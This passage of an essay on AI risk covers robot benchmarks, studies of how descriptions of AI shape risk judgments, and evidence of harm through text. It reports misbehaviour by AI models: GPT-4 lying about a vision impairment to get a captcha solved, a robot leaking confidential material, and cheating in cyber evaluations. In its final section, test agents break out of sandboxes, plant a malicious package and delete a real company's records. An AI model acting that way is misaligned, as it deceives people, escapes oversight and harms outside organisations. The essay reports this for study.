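But feedback doesn't have to come through a body. Programming agents, for example, already get some from error messages. The AI-found proofs also show that systems without bodies can learn at least some kinds of abstract reasoning, though they learned it from people, who have bodies.

Daniel Story, another philosopher on Daily Nous, points to Chen and colleagues' definition of general intelligence, which covers almost all human cognitive tasks. If controlling one's limbs is a cognitive task, the alien on the radio might be highly intelligent and still not meet the definition. Chen and colleagues could answer that "almost all" leaves room for an exception, or that moving a limb isn't cognitive. Either answer would save their conclusion, but only by settling what the words mean. Robot trials, unlike the definition, can show how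 much of a physical failure comes from poor thinking.

### Butter-Bench

Many household robots use two models. A language model, sometimes called the orchestrator, interprets the request and decides what to do next. A vision-language-action model, the executor, turns each decision into movements. When such a robot fails, either model could be the cause.

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested the orchestrator alone by using a robot too simple to need an executor. The robot was a small wheeled machine with a camera, a laser scanner and a tray, but no arms. The language model chose one action at a time, such as driving to a point on the map, turning, taking a photograph or sending someone a message. The robot's own software handled steering and obstacles.

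The researchers divided the job of delivering butter in an office into five tasks and also tested the whole delivery. Six language models tried each task five times. For comparison, three people controlled the same robot through a web page with the same tools, without knowing the building or the tasks in advance.

| Task | Average of six models | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find packages near the exit | 63% | 100% | 100% |
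| Identify the bag with the butter | 43% | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until someone has taken the butter | 10% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| Make the whole delivery | 27% | 40% | 100% |

People averaged 95%, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 40%. With only five attempts at each task, small differences between models mean little. A model with a 20% chance of success would fail all five attempts about a third of the time. But none of the six models ever noticed that the recipient had left the marked spot, a total of 30 failures.

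People did well with the same robot, so its hardware can't explain the gap. The models' written reasoning shows several causes. In one run, Grok 4 left for its charger six seconds after announcing that the butter had arrived. Claude Opus 4.1 correctly identified a paper grocery bag as the likely one, but it turned too far while trying to get a better view, lost its bearings and gave up. GPT-5 moved a little closer, read a sticker about chilling perishables and chose the right bag.

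Claude Opus 4.1 got the best score on route planning, but Sharrock and colleagues attributed this to luck. The models kept choosing points in a straight line towards the kitchen, regardless of the walls, and repeated failures sometimes let the robot drift round the corner.

Google had trained one of the six models, Gemini ER 1.5, to reason about physical surroundings. It scored 27%, below the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that training, because Google hasn't said which Gemini model it built ER 1.5 from, and that model may have been smaller than 2.5 Pro. All six models date from 2025, so the scores are a better guide to the kinds of mistakes language models make with robots than to how often the models of late 2026 make them.

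### Project Fetch

A language model can also affect a robot by writing its software. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a one-day experiment in August 2025 in which eight Anthropic employees, none of them robotics experts, tried to get robot dogs to fetch beach balls. Anthropic randomly assigned four to a team that could use Claude and four to a team that could not.

The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its largest advantage was in connecting a computer to the robot dog and its sensors, where the other team believed some wrong information online and eventually needed a hint from the organisers. The team without Claude was faster at writing a program to steer the dog and at tracking the dog's position. Two teams are too few for a reliable estimate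 of how much Claude helped, and the volunteers normally used Claude every day, so working without it may have slowed them more than it would slow other people.

Neither team got its robot dog to retrieve the ball autonomously. Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do the tasks unaided either, because it got stuck connecting to the robot.

Ten months later, Anthropic ran another trial with a newer model and no human team. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) connected a laptop running Claude Opus 4.7 to the dog, typed the first instruction and then only approved the model's commands. They repeated the trial three times. Both human teams had completed four of the tasks, taking 181 minutes with Claude and 361 minutes without. Opus 4.7 completed the same four in an average of 9 minutes and 35 seconds. Anthropic had made no special effort to improve its models at robotics.

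Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It found the ball, moved the robot dog behind it and knocked it towards the starting point, but couldn't control it well enough to bring it back. People using a handheld controller could fetch the ball after some practice. They saw it drifting off course, compared the drift with their last command and adjusted the next one. Engineers call this closed-loop control, and it depends on quick, repeated corrections more than on a good initial plan. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the dog was physically able to do it.

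### Models that produce movements

For tasks that require hands, unlike fetching a ball with a robot dog, developers train vision-language-action models on recordings of robots at work. These models receive camera images and an instruction, and output movements, such as how far to bend each joint.

Physical Intelligence released such a model in April 2026. Its paper *π0.7* (2026) reports that the model can combine skills from different tasks to do new ones, such as operating unfamiliar kitchen appliances. In one trial, the model controlled a two-armed industrial robot, though the company had no recordings of that robot folding laundry. The robot folded T-shirts successfully 80% of the time, according to The Decoder. ForkLog adds that this was comparable to the success rate of people with hundreds of hours of practice operating robots by remote control.

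In July, Google DeepMind announced a model that controls a humanoid robot's whole body, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes as control "from feet to fingertips". Its dexterity still lagged, noted Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids*. The company followed it on 10 November with a model for finer work, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls its most capable yet. DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西, in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), gives these success rates:

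| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Take a hanging mug down and put it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | 0% | 52% |

DeepMind also tried the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of loose bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that one model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands, and that together they succeeded 96% of the time. DeepMind did not give the number of attempts or the robot's speed. If the 96% refers to single brackets, a robot that handled 500 in a shift would make about 20 mistakes that someone would have to find and correct.

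These robots are improving quickly, but their success rates still vary widely from task to task. A robot that sorts parts almost reliably in a factory may succeed in only half its attempts to use a dustpan, which a child can do.

### Following one cup of coffee

A household robot asked to bring a coffee has to understand the request, plan the steps, find the mug, take it off its hook and deal with anything that goes wrong. In the trials, robots failed at every stage, for different reasons.

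A language model has no trouble understanding a request for coffee. It is more likely to miss what the person left unsaid, for example that the robot should bring the coffee to them if they move to another room. The models tested in Butter-Bench made this mistake.

The executor must also connect the words to the right object and movement. Physical Intelligence tested this in an earlier model, π0.5, by scoring instruction-following separately from success. The robot followed the instruction 86% of the time and succeeded 83% of the time. When the company left recordings from other robots out of the training data, the robot followed only 74% of instructions. Leaving out recordings from other places lowered this to 66%, but leaving out material from the web made no difference in this test. So even the link between words and actions relied on varied physical data.

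How a person words a request can also greatly affect whether a robot succeeds. In an early trial with an air fryer, π0.7 succeeded 5% of the time. After the researchers spent about half an hour improving their explanation of the task, the rate rose to 95%, according to BusinessGhana. The robot's arms were the same in both cases, so clumsiness did not explain the first result.

Language models can easily list the steps for making coffee, and Opus 4.7 planned and wrote software for the robot dog much faster than people did. The Butter-Bench models had much more trouble planning a route on a map and tried to drive through walls. Success at one kind of planning is therefore weak evidence of success at another.

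Visual mistakes made up most of the errors on Humanity's First Exam, and a robot can act on such mistakes. The Butter-Bench models often confused stairs with ramps. One model drove a robot closer to some stairs to photograph them as a warning, misjudged the movement and sent it over the edge.

Gemini Robotics 2.5 would still fail to move a hanging mug to the table about one time in four. The missing data Goldberg describes matters most for grasping, because a robot can't learn from text how a slipping handle feels.

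A person who reaches for a mug and misses tries again without thinking about it, but language models controlling robots have had trouble recovering when something goes wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't adjust quickly enough when a beach ball drifted, and Claude Opus 4.1 lost its way after turning too far. During the development of Butter-Bench, a faulty charging dock left a robot controlled by Claude Sonnet 3.5 with a failing battery, and the model produced pages of melodramatic text, including a musical about docking. Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce this behavior with newer models.

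A hypothetical example shows why it is useful to find the faulty stage. Suppose a robot succeeds 95% of the time at each of understanding, planning and seeing, lifts the mug 75% of the time, and never recovers from an error. It will deliver the mug in 0.95³ × 0.75, or 64%, of attempts. Perfect reasoning and vision would raise this only to 75%. If the robot could instead notice a missed grasp and try once more, it would lift the mug 94% of the time and deliver it in 80% of attempts.

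### What physical failures reveal about intelligence

Changing one part of the system at a time can separate weak reasoning from weak control. Butter-Bench replaced the language model with a person and kept the robot, so the gap of 55 percentage points must come from how the models interpreted images, understood people and chose actions. The comparison doesn't isolate reasoning completely, because the human operators could also see what was in the robot's photographs better than the models could. For π0.7, the useful comparison is with practised people operating robots by remote control. If they fold a T-shirt no better than the model does, the remaining failures are probably due more to the robot's hands and cameras than to the model.

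If a robot leaves before anyone has taken the butter, that counts against the intelligence of the model controlling it on any of the usual definitions, including those that exclude physical skill. A purely digital agent could make the same mistake by closing a customer's request before the customer confirms that the problem is solved. If the robot drops a mug, that counts against the model's intelligence only if the definition includes motor control.

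A better argument for treating clumsiness as evidence is that it suggests inefficient learning, and many people regard quick learning as a central part of intelligence. A person can usually work out an unfamiliar coffee maker in a few minutes, while a robot may need many recordings of similar machines. Chen and colleagues reply, in a passage that a commenter quotes on Daily Nous, that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. That reply works well for a skill that is already complete, but less well for a household robot, which has something to learn in every new kitchen. Trials with unfamiliar appliances and robots are therefore more informative about intelligence than a high score on a movement the model has practised.

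### Harm that needs no hands

Physical weakness rules out some dangers. A language model can't carry a crate or repair its own power supply without a suitable robot or a person to do it. But it needs no dexterity to cause physical effects through a machine that already accepts commands from a computer, such as a pump or an electric lock. Opus 4.7 failed with the beach ball, but it had connected to the robot dog's camera and laser scanner within minutes, and connecting is the difficult part for many machines.

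People can also do physical tasks for a model. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, Claude ran a small shop in the company's office while people did the physical work. A model that can pay, instruct or deceive someone can use that person's skills, so its own score at folding laundry doesn't limit what the person might do for it.

The Butter-Bench robot could do harm with only a camera and a messaging account. Sharrock and colleagues made it appear that the robot's battery was running low and its charger was broken, then asked the models for confidential information in return for a repair. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a photograph of an open laptop with a confidential document on its screen, though it may not have recognised what the document was. GPT-5 refused to share the text on the screen but revealed where the laptop was.

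A robot can be dangerous because it is clumsy, as in the stairs example. With a capable robot, there is also the risk that someone may talk it into causing harm. Alongside Gemini Robotics 2.5, DeepMind published a test of hundreds of harmful requests disguised as normal ones. 凤凰网 reports that a different model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for the earlier Gemini Robotics ER 2.

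The present weakness of robots isn't a reliable safeguard for the future either. Narayanan calls it "false comfort" to assume that robotics will improve slowly because it is hard. People used to cite computer vision as an example of Moravec's paradox, until neural networks suddenly became much better at recognising objects in about 2012. The main scientific ideas behind that advance already existed when Moravec published his book.

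## Surveys and experiments on how descriptions of AI affect judgments of risk

Slow progress in robotics gives people false comfort, and Kempt and Lavie suspect that the word "parrot" does too. The text-predictor argument can make the public complacent only if people who hear that a model just predicts words conclude that it is safer. Researchers can test this by giving similar groups of people different descriptions of the same technology and comparing their answers. Several experiments have done something similar, but most measured trust in the model or beliefs about its mind rather than how dangerous people thought it was.

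### What people compare AI with

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete a sentence beginning "AI is like". Between May 2023 and August 2024, they recruited 12,933 people in monthly rounds who closely matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and education. They sorted 11,790 usable answers into groups, first with software and then by hand. The most common comparisons were with a tool such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%). A few people chose a genie (4%), a god (1%) or a thief (0.5%).

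None of the 20 main groups was for parrots or text predictors. The closest was the mirror (4%), which covered things that imitate people. One participant wrote that AI is "a computer predicting the next word" and has no understanding. Cheng and colleagues scored every answer for warmth and competence by comparing it with lists of words. That participant's answer scored negative on both, while the vast majority scored positive on both. Each person gave only one comparison, so someone who wrote "brain" might still have agreed that AI predicts text, but text prediction was apparently not the first thing most people thought of.

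Over the period, people compared AI less often to a computer and more often to a friend or teacher. The share of metaphors that implied something human rose by 34%. People who chose warmer or more human-like metaphors also tended to trust AI more. The survey can't show that the metaphors caused the trust, because people who already trust AI may choose warmer metaphors.

### Beliefs about a model's mind

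*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 470 US adults who knew little about AI, recruited in November 2024. The researchers randomly assigned each person to watch one of three videos, or none, so that they could test whether the videos caused any differences between the groups. The videos lasted less than five minutes and had the same narrator and much the same opening and ending. The "machine" video explained that language models "simply predict what word comes next" and described how they choose each word by its probability. The "tool" video gave uses and tips, and the "companion" video presented models as social beings that can show empathy.

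Everyone then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions and feeling tired. People who had seen the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, and everyone else gave 2.40. The machine video, which explained next-word prediction, did not lower the ratings. Ratings of emotional capacities had little room to fall because they were already close to the bottom of the scale. But ratings of cognitive capacities, such as reasoning and knowing things, averaged about 4.5 outside the companion group, and the machine video didn't lower those either. The companion video had the same effect on 604 new participants in August 2025.

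The machine video made people feel more positive about language models. Those who watched it rated their overall feelings at 4.98 out of 7, compared with 4.48 for people who saw no video. They were also more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted. This is the study's best evidence that the description might be reassuring, but people can like something without thinking it is safe.

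Viewers of the machine video heard only Step 1 of the text-predictor argument. The narrator never said that models lack understanding or that they are harmless, and on average viewers did not reach Step 3 on their own. Someone who hears the whole argument from a confident columnist might react differently.

### Trust in a model's answers

In the 2025 study, Chen and colleagues also asked participants eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. One was whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. For each question, participants saw an answer and an explanation from a fictional model called Theta. Half of the explanations contained a contradiction, such as a "yes" followed by a statement that diving there is completely banned.

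Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen. The machine video made a difference only when Theta contradicted itself. In those cases, people who had watched it agreed with Theta 57% of the time, compared with 62% across all the groups. When Theta was consistent, they agreed 87% of the time, slightly more than average. So the video seems to have made people read more critically without making them distrust everything. This counts against the worry that a mechanical description makes people more vulnerable, at least to bad answers.

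A study of health advice suggests something similar. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) showed 500 US adults the same five chatbot conversations, on subjects such as diabetes and loneliness. A randomly chosen group of 116 saw only the usual line about AI making mistakes. The other 384 first read cards about either general risks or health-specific risks, each with an example of a bad answer. Some people in each of these two groups also read cards explaining how the risks arise, including that a model generates text from probabilities.

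On a scale from 1 to 5, trust in the models averaged 3.13 among people who had not read risk cards and 2.73 among those who had. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks. Explaining the mechanism did not raise trust and seemed to lower it a little further, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but the main test did not rule out chance (p = 0.071). A second test gave p = 0.046, so there may be a small effect that a larger study would confirm.

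Zhou and colleagues also asked participants two questions about how language models work and how to treat their answers. Among people who had not read the risk cards, those who did worst on these questions trusted the models most. On health advice, the less informed participants therefore tended to trust the models too much, rather than show the underestimation that Kempt and Lavie fear. But two questions are a crude measure of knowledge, and trusting a chatbot's advice about arthritis differs from thinking that AI could never do serious harm. A person can both distrust the advice and dismiss the danger because they think the chatbot is only guessing words.

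### Judgments of danger

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, asked about danger. Between January and May 2026, they had Americans without a background in computing answer questions before and after reading seven or eight pages about AI. They kept the responses of the 815 people who passed a reading test. Four groups read about either language models or recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films, in either human-like or plain language. The human-like version said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group read articles warning of catastrophe, including an account of an AI model that attempted blackmail in a simulated company.

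The researchers compared results using Bayes factors, which measure how much more probable the data are under one hypothesis than another. The data on fear of losing control of AI were about seven times as probable if human-like wording made no meaningful difference as if it made one. The ratio was similar for how people divided responsibility for harm between the user, the developer and the AI system. These figures combine both kinds of technology. For language models alone, the result on loss of control was inconclusive.

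The warning text had clearer effects. The table gives the average change in each group's answers on five-point scales:

| Text | AI's effect on society (higher is better) | Confidence in safety testing | Fear of losing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like | +0.13 | +0.18 | −0.29 |
| Language models, plain | +0.13 | +0.27 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like | +0.10 | +0.16 | −0.75 |
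| Recommendation systems, plain | +0.05 | +0.13 | −0.69 |
| Warning of catastrophe | −0.40 | −0.32 | −0.14 |

In the last column, even people who had read about catastrophe seem to have become less afraid of losing control, probably because the questions changed. People first judged mild statements, such as that AI can influence opinions, and later judged stronger ones, such as that people may be unable to turn off advanced AI, which fewer agreed with. Hou and colleagues looked only at the change within the warning group, and the result was inconclusive. But fear fell less in that group than in any other, as one would expect if the warnings had increased it.

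People therefore responded much more to what a text claimed than to whether its verbs were human-like. Hou and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Nanna Inie, Emily Bender and others that also found no overall effect of such wording on trust. Both results come from short exposure, and years of headlines about machines that "think" could have a larger effect. The results also don't show that "it only predicts text" has no effect, because that sentence makes a claim about what the system is, and claims did change people's minds.

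### Experts who expect AI to remain a tool

Experts know how language models work, so an explanation of next-word prediction is hardly news to them. They still disagree about the danger. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed a survey to 1,090 people who worked in machine learning or had published on it, and about 10% replied. Most of the 111 respondents were academics, and only about ten were safety researchers. They rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 5:

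| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Experts who agreed with one of the first three statements tended to agree with the other two. Field calls this cluster the "controllable tool" view of AI and contrasts it with an "uncontrollable agent" view. The "controllable tool" view resembles the last part of the text-predictor argument.

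The correlation doesn't show that experts reach their view of risk in this way. An expert who already finds talk of catastrophe silly may adopt the tool view because it gives them a reason to dismiss such talk. Something else may also produce both beliefs, such as a person's job or the colleagues and reading that come with it, since safety researchers disagreed with both statements and people in industry leaned towards both. Judging by the averages in the table, however, differences between the three groups would by themselves produce a correlation of only about 0.09, whereas Field's diagram of linked beliefs includes only correlations of at least 0.25. Occupation therefore can't be the whole explanation, but a general optimism about technology could produce the same pattern within each group.

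The low response rate could also exaggerate the link. If people with firm, consistent opinions on either side were the most likely to reply, the two beliefs would be more strongly correlated among respondents than among experts overall.

Field's survey included a small experiment. Each respondent read either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this part of the survey, about 22 per text, so only a large effect would have been detectable. Even a clear effect would not have answered the question, because a warning can change beliefs about goals and danger at the same time.

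An expert can think that catastrophic risks are overstated without thinking that they are negligible. About 43% of respondents agreed that these risks are overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. These figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements.

### The dispute over human-like language

Kempt and Lavie fear that the parrot image weakens support for regulation, whereas Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) warns about human-like terms. It argues that when a law or headline describes an AI system as "deciding" something, readers lose sight of the people who chose its data, its objective and how its output is used. Human-like terms can also lead users to trust a system too much, and they help companies sell ordinary software as something more.

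Brookings recommends that laws reserve "decide" for people and institutions and use verbs such as "classify", "score" and "rank" for machines. Lawmakers would write that a named contractor uses a particular face-matching program with a stated threshold, rather than that AI verifies a person's identity. A government buying a system that can "see an apple" should specify the kind of image and the acceptable error rate.

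Much like the sceptics, the commentary describes language models as systems that produce the next most likely output without intent or understanding. Yet it concludes that companies need closer supervision, because if the models can't make decisions, someone else must have made them. So the same description can support stricter rules as easily as a lack of concern.

The experiments only weakly support the claim that human-like language inflates trust. Cheng and colleagues found that trust correlated with human-like metaphors, but Chen and colleagues found that people who had watched the companion video trusted models' outputs less than those who had watched the tool video (4.31 against 4.77 out of 7). Hou and colleagues found no sign that human-like wording shifted blame away from developers. Brookings has a stronger case about product design, such as realistic voices and named personas,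 which these experiments did not test. Its advice on drafting laws doesn't depend on readers' psychology, because an inspector can check a machine's error rate but not whether it "sees".

The recommended verbs fit some systems better than others. "Score" and "rank" accurately describe what a face-matching program does. But an agent that works on a computer for hours chooses many of its own intermediate steps, and if it deletes a customer's files, it's possible that no person selected that command. People did choose to give the agent permission to delete files, and a law can hold them responsible for that choice. But a description that omits the agent's choice of steps also omits why the permission was risky.

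There is less evidence for Kempt and Lavie's worry about regulation. None of these experiments told people that models are parrots and then asked whether governments should regulate the models. The warmer feelings after the machine video are consistent with the worry, but the more careful reading of Theta's answers is not. Both worries may still be justified, even about the same person. Someone might follow a chatbot's medical advice without checking it and also dismiss the idea that the model behind it could break into a hospital's computers.

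### The untested link

To persuade people, the text-predictor argument has to take them from "it predicts text" to "it doesn't understand or want anything", and from there to "it poses little risk". Chen and colleagues tested the first step directly, though only with a neutral explanation, and found no effect. The only evidence on the second step is Field's correlation among experts. None of these studies tested the whole argument by telling some people that a model predicts text and then asking everyone how dangerous it is.

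An experiment could do this with a short description of a real AI product and three optional sentences:

- The system produces its output by predicting the next word.
- Many experts think that it has no understanding and no goals.
- It can run commands on a computer and work on a task for hours.

Researchers would include or leave out each of the three sentences at random, which gives eight versions, and replace any omitted sentence with a neutral fact of the same length. With 800 participants, they would have about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations from any one sentence. To find out whether one sentence changes the effect of another by that much, they would need about four times as many people.

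Surveys should ask about each harm separately. People who learn that a model predicts words may expect more bad advice from it but fewer deliberate attacks, and these changes could cancel out in a single question about "risk". Participants could rate the chance and severity of bad advice, fraud, computer break-ins and loss of human control. They could also say whether they support compulsory safety tests and which permissions they would give an AI agent on their own computer, such as reading files, deleting them or making payments. Researchers should repeat the questions a month later, since the effect of reading a description once may wear off.

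If the first sentence makes people feel safer and the third cancels that effect, the description reassures them because of what it leaves out. If only the second sentence makes them feel safer, "it just predicts text" reassures people only when the speaker states the conclusion.

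## Evidence of harm from systems that act through text

Even if a language model only predicts text, that text can lead to harm in three main ways. It can change what people believe or do. It can contain code or commands that run on computers, as happens when a model works as an agent. Advice in it can also help a person do something harmful that they couldn't have done alone.

In the talk *AI risk as a global environmental problem*, the mathematician Häggström (2023) answers the objection that a truly dangerous AI would have to affect the physical world, not just write in text windows. Häggström replies that an AI without robots has "an excellent alternative: humans", and that it would need to be capable of social manipulation. One example is a safety test in which GPT-4 got past a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The model told an online worker that it had a vision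 impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle for it. The testers still concluded that GPT-4 was probably not yet able to gather resources and copy itself on its own.

Häggström's reply refutes the idea that a system needs a body to be dangerous. It doesn't establish how easily a model can get people to do things, but researchers can measure that.

### Words that change what people believe or do

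In a persuasion trial, researchers randomly assign some people to talk with a model that tries to change their mind and others to a control group, then compare the two groups' opinions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, did this with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved opinions by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. In a follow-up a month after one of the experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

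A model's size affected its persuasiveness less than how developers had trained it. Ten times as much computing power in pretraining added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart. A small model with 8 billion weights gained about 3 points when a second model chose the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. That made it at least as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o, so someone who wants to mislead people doesn't need the most capable model. Models were most persuasive when prompted to supply facts and evidence, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

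*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether conversations with AI models could get UK adults to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. Signing took more effort than changing a survey answer, because a signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. In two experiments with 14,779 participants in total, persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points compared with chats on a neutral subject. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause.

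Participants in both sets of experiments were paid to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*) tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three US states, who spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version with secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Everyone else used the normal version, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

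Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no vote about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the effect of covert persuasion corresponds to about 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, and the effect of the open conversation corresponds to about 21 points.

The main obstacle was that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to talk about the economy. Assignment to the covert group raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only those people, the average effect on them was 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations. That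 is only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so a passing mention must also have been less persuasive than a sustained argument. Some users also noticed, and the covert group rated the chatbot as more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

Velez and colleagues kept their instructions subtle and did not train the model to persuade, so a determined company might have a larger effect. But they chose an issue on which few people have firm views and paid participants to chat at least ten times a week, both of which should have made persuasion easier. The result is good evidence that trials with paid conversations overstate how much a chatbot can change its users' politics without their noticing.

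It tells us less about fraud, because a fraudster starts the conversation and chooses its subject. Carlini (2025), in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, notes that a convincing personal scam used to take hours or days of research, so criminals reserved it for valuable targets. Suppose this research costs $200 per target and each victim loses $1,000. The scam makes money only if more than 20% of targets fall for it. If a model can do the research for $1, that threshold falls to 0.1%. A model could therefore do more damage than a human con artist even if it fooled a much smaller share of its targets.

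### Code and commands that run on computers

In a cyber evaluation, an agent attacks computers that researchers have set up as targets. In the simplest kind, a capture-the-flag exercise, the agent has to retrieve a protected piece of data. A cyber range simulates a whole organisation's network. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, built a range that takes 32 steps to complete. Airbus Protect (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, succeeding in 30% of its attempts. GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one of AISI's attack simulations from start to finish.

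If every step had to work the first time, an agent would need to succeed at each one about 96% of the time to finish 30% of its attempts. In practice an agent can try again, so a long exercise also tests whether it notices a failure and finds another way. Saba argued that a text predictor could not do this.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) also reports that the ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and that the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. Completing a range therefore doesn't show that Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended company. However, the model was still improving at 100 million tokens, the largest budget AISI tried, so a test with a smaller budget would have underestimated it. AISI has found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capabilities, so a solved exercise isn't always evidence of the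 skill it was meant to test.

### Advice that helps a person do harm

A model that explains something dangerous increases the risk only if the user couldn't have done as well without it. Researchers therefore compare novices who have a model with novices who have only the internet. Two studies published in February 2026 made this comparison in biology and got very different results.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of problems that people could solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without (plausible range 2.6 to 6.9). Experts with only the internet tried four of the problem sets, and novices with models beat them on three. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best results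 the models could produce.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports on a randomised trial in a real laboratory, the largest and longest of its kind. The trial mainly tested whether access to models helped novices complete a particular series of practical tasks. Access did not help, but few people in either group finished, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference. People with models tended to get further through the procedures, and they completed one task, growing cells, sooner and in fewer attempts. Those who used the models more did no better than those who used them less.

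The problems in Zhang's study had written answers, which a model can supply. Laboratory work also needs practical skills that are hard to put into words, and a novice who asks the wrong question may get a fluent but useless reply. Many biology benchmarks use questions that experts wrote in technical language, so they don't test whether a model can help someone who doesn't know the terms. The laboratory trial is somewhat reassuring about mid-2025 models, but a malicious person could practise for longer than the trial lasted or recruit someone with experience. The trial is weaker evidence about late-2026 models.

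### What these tests measure that language tests do not

Researchers score the tests as follows:

| Test | What they score |
|---|---|
| Minimal pair | Whether the model gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability |
| Turing test | Whether a judge takes the model for a person |
| Persuasion trial | How far opinions or actions differ between people who did and did not talk with the model |
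| Cyber range | How much of an attack the agent completes |
| Novice trial | How much more people achieve with the model than without it |

The last three measure effects outside the conversation. A persuasion trial or a novice trial also needs a control group, because the harm a model adds is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. That difference doesn't depend only on how well the model writes, since a flawless explanation can add nothing to what a search engine would have found, and a clumsy one can get a beginner past the step where most people give up.

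All these tests measure what a model can do when asked. They don't show whether it would do harm that nobody asked for, and in 2026 several models did such harm during the tests.

### Break-ins during tests in 2026

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. According to McKerchar, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, one of its test agents had got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and found three more break-ins, which it announced in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It later found a fourth. In September it published a longer study, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, in which Anthropic describes what each model did:

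| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where 15 outside systems installed it, then got into a real security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mistook a real company for the fictional target with a similar name, downloaded its users' data in bulk and deleted records |
| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated organisations' accounts, then stopped when it recognised that they were real |
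| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |

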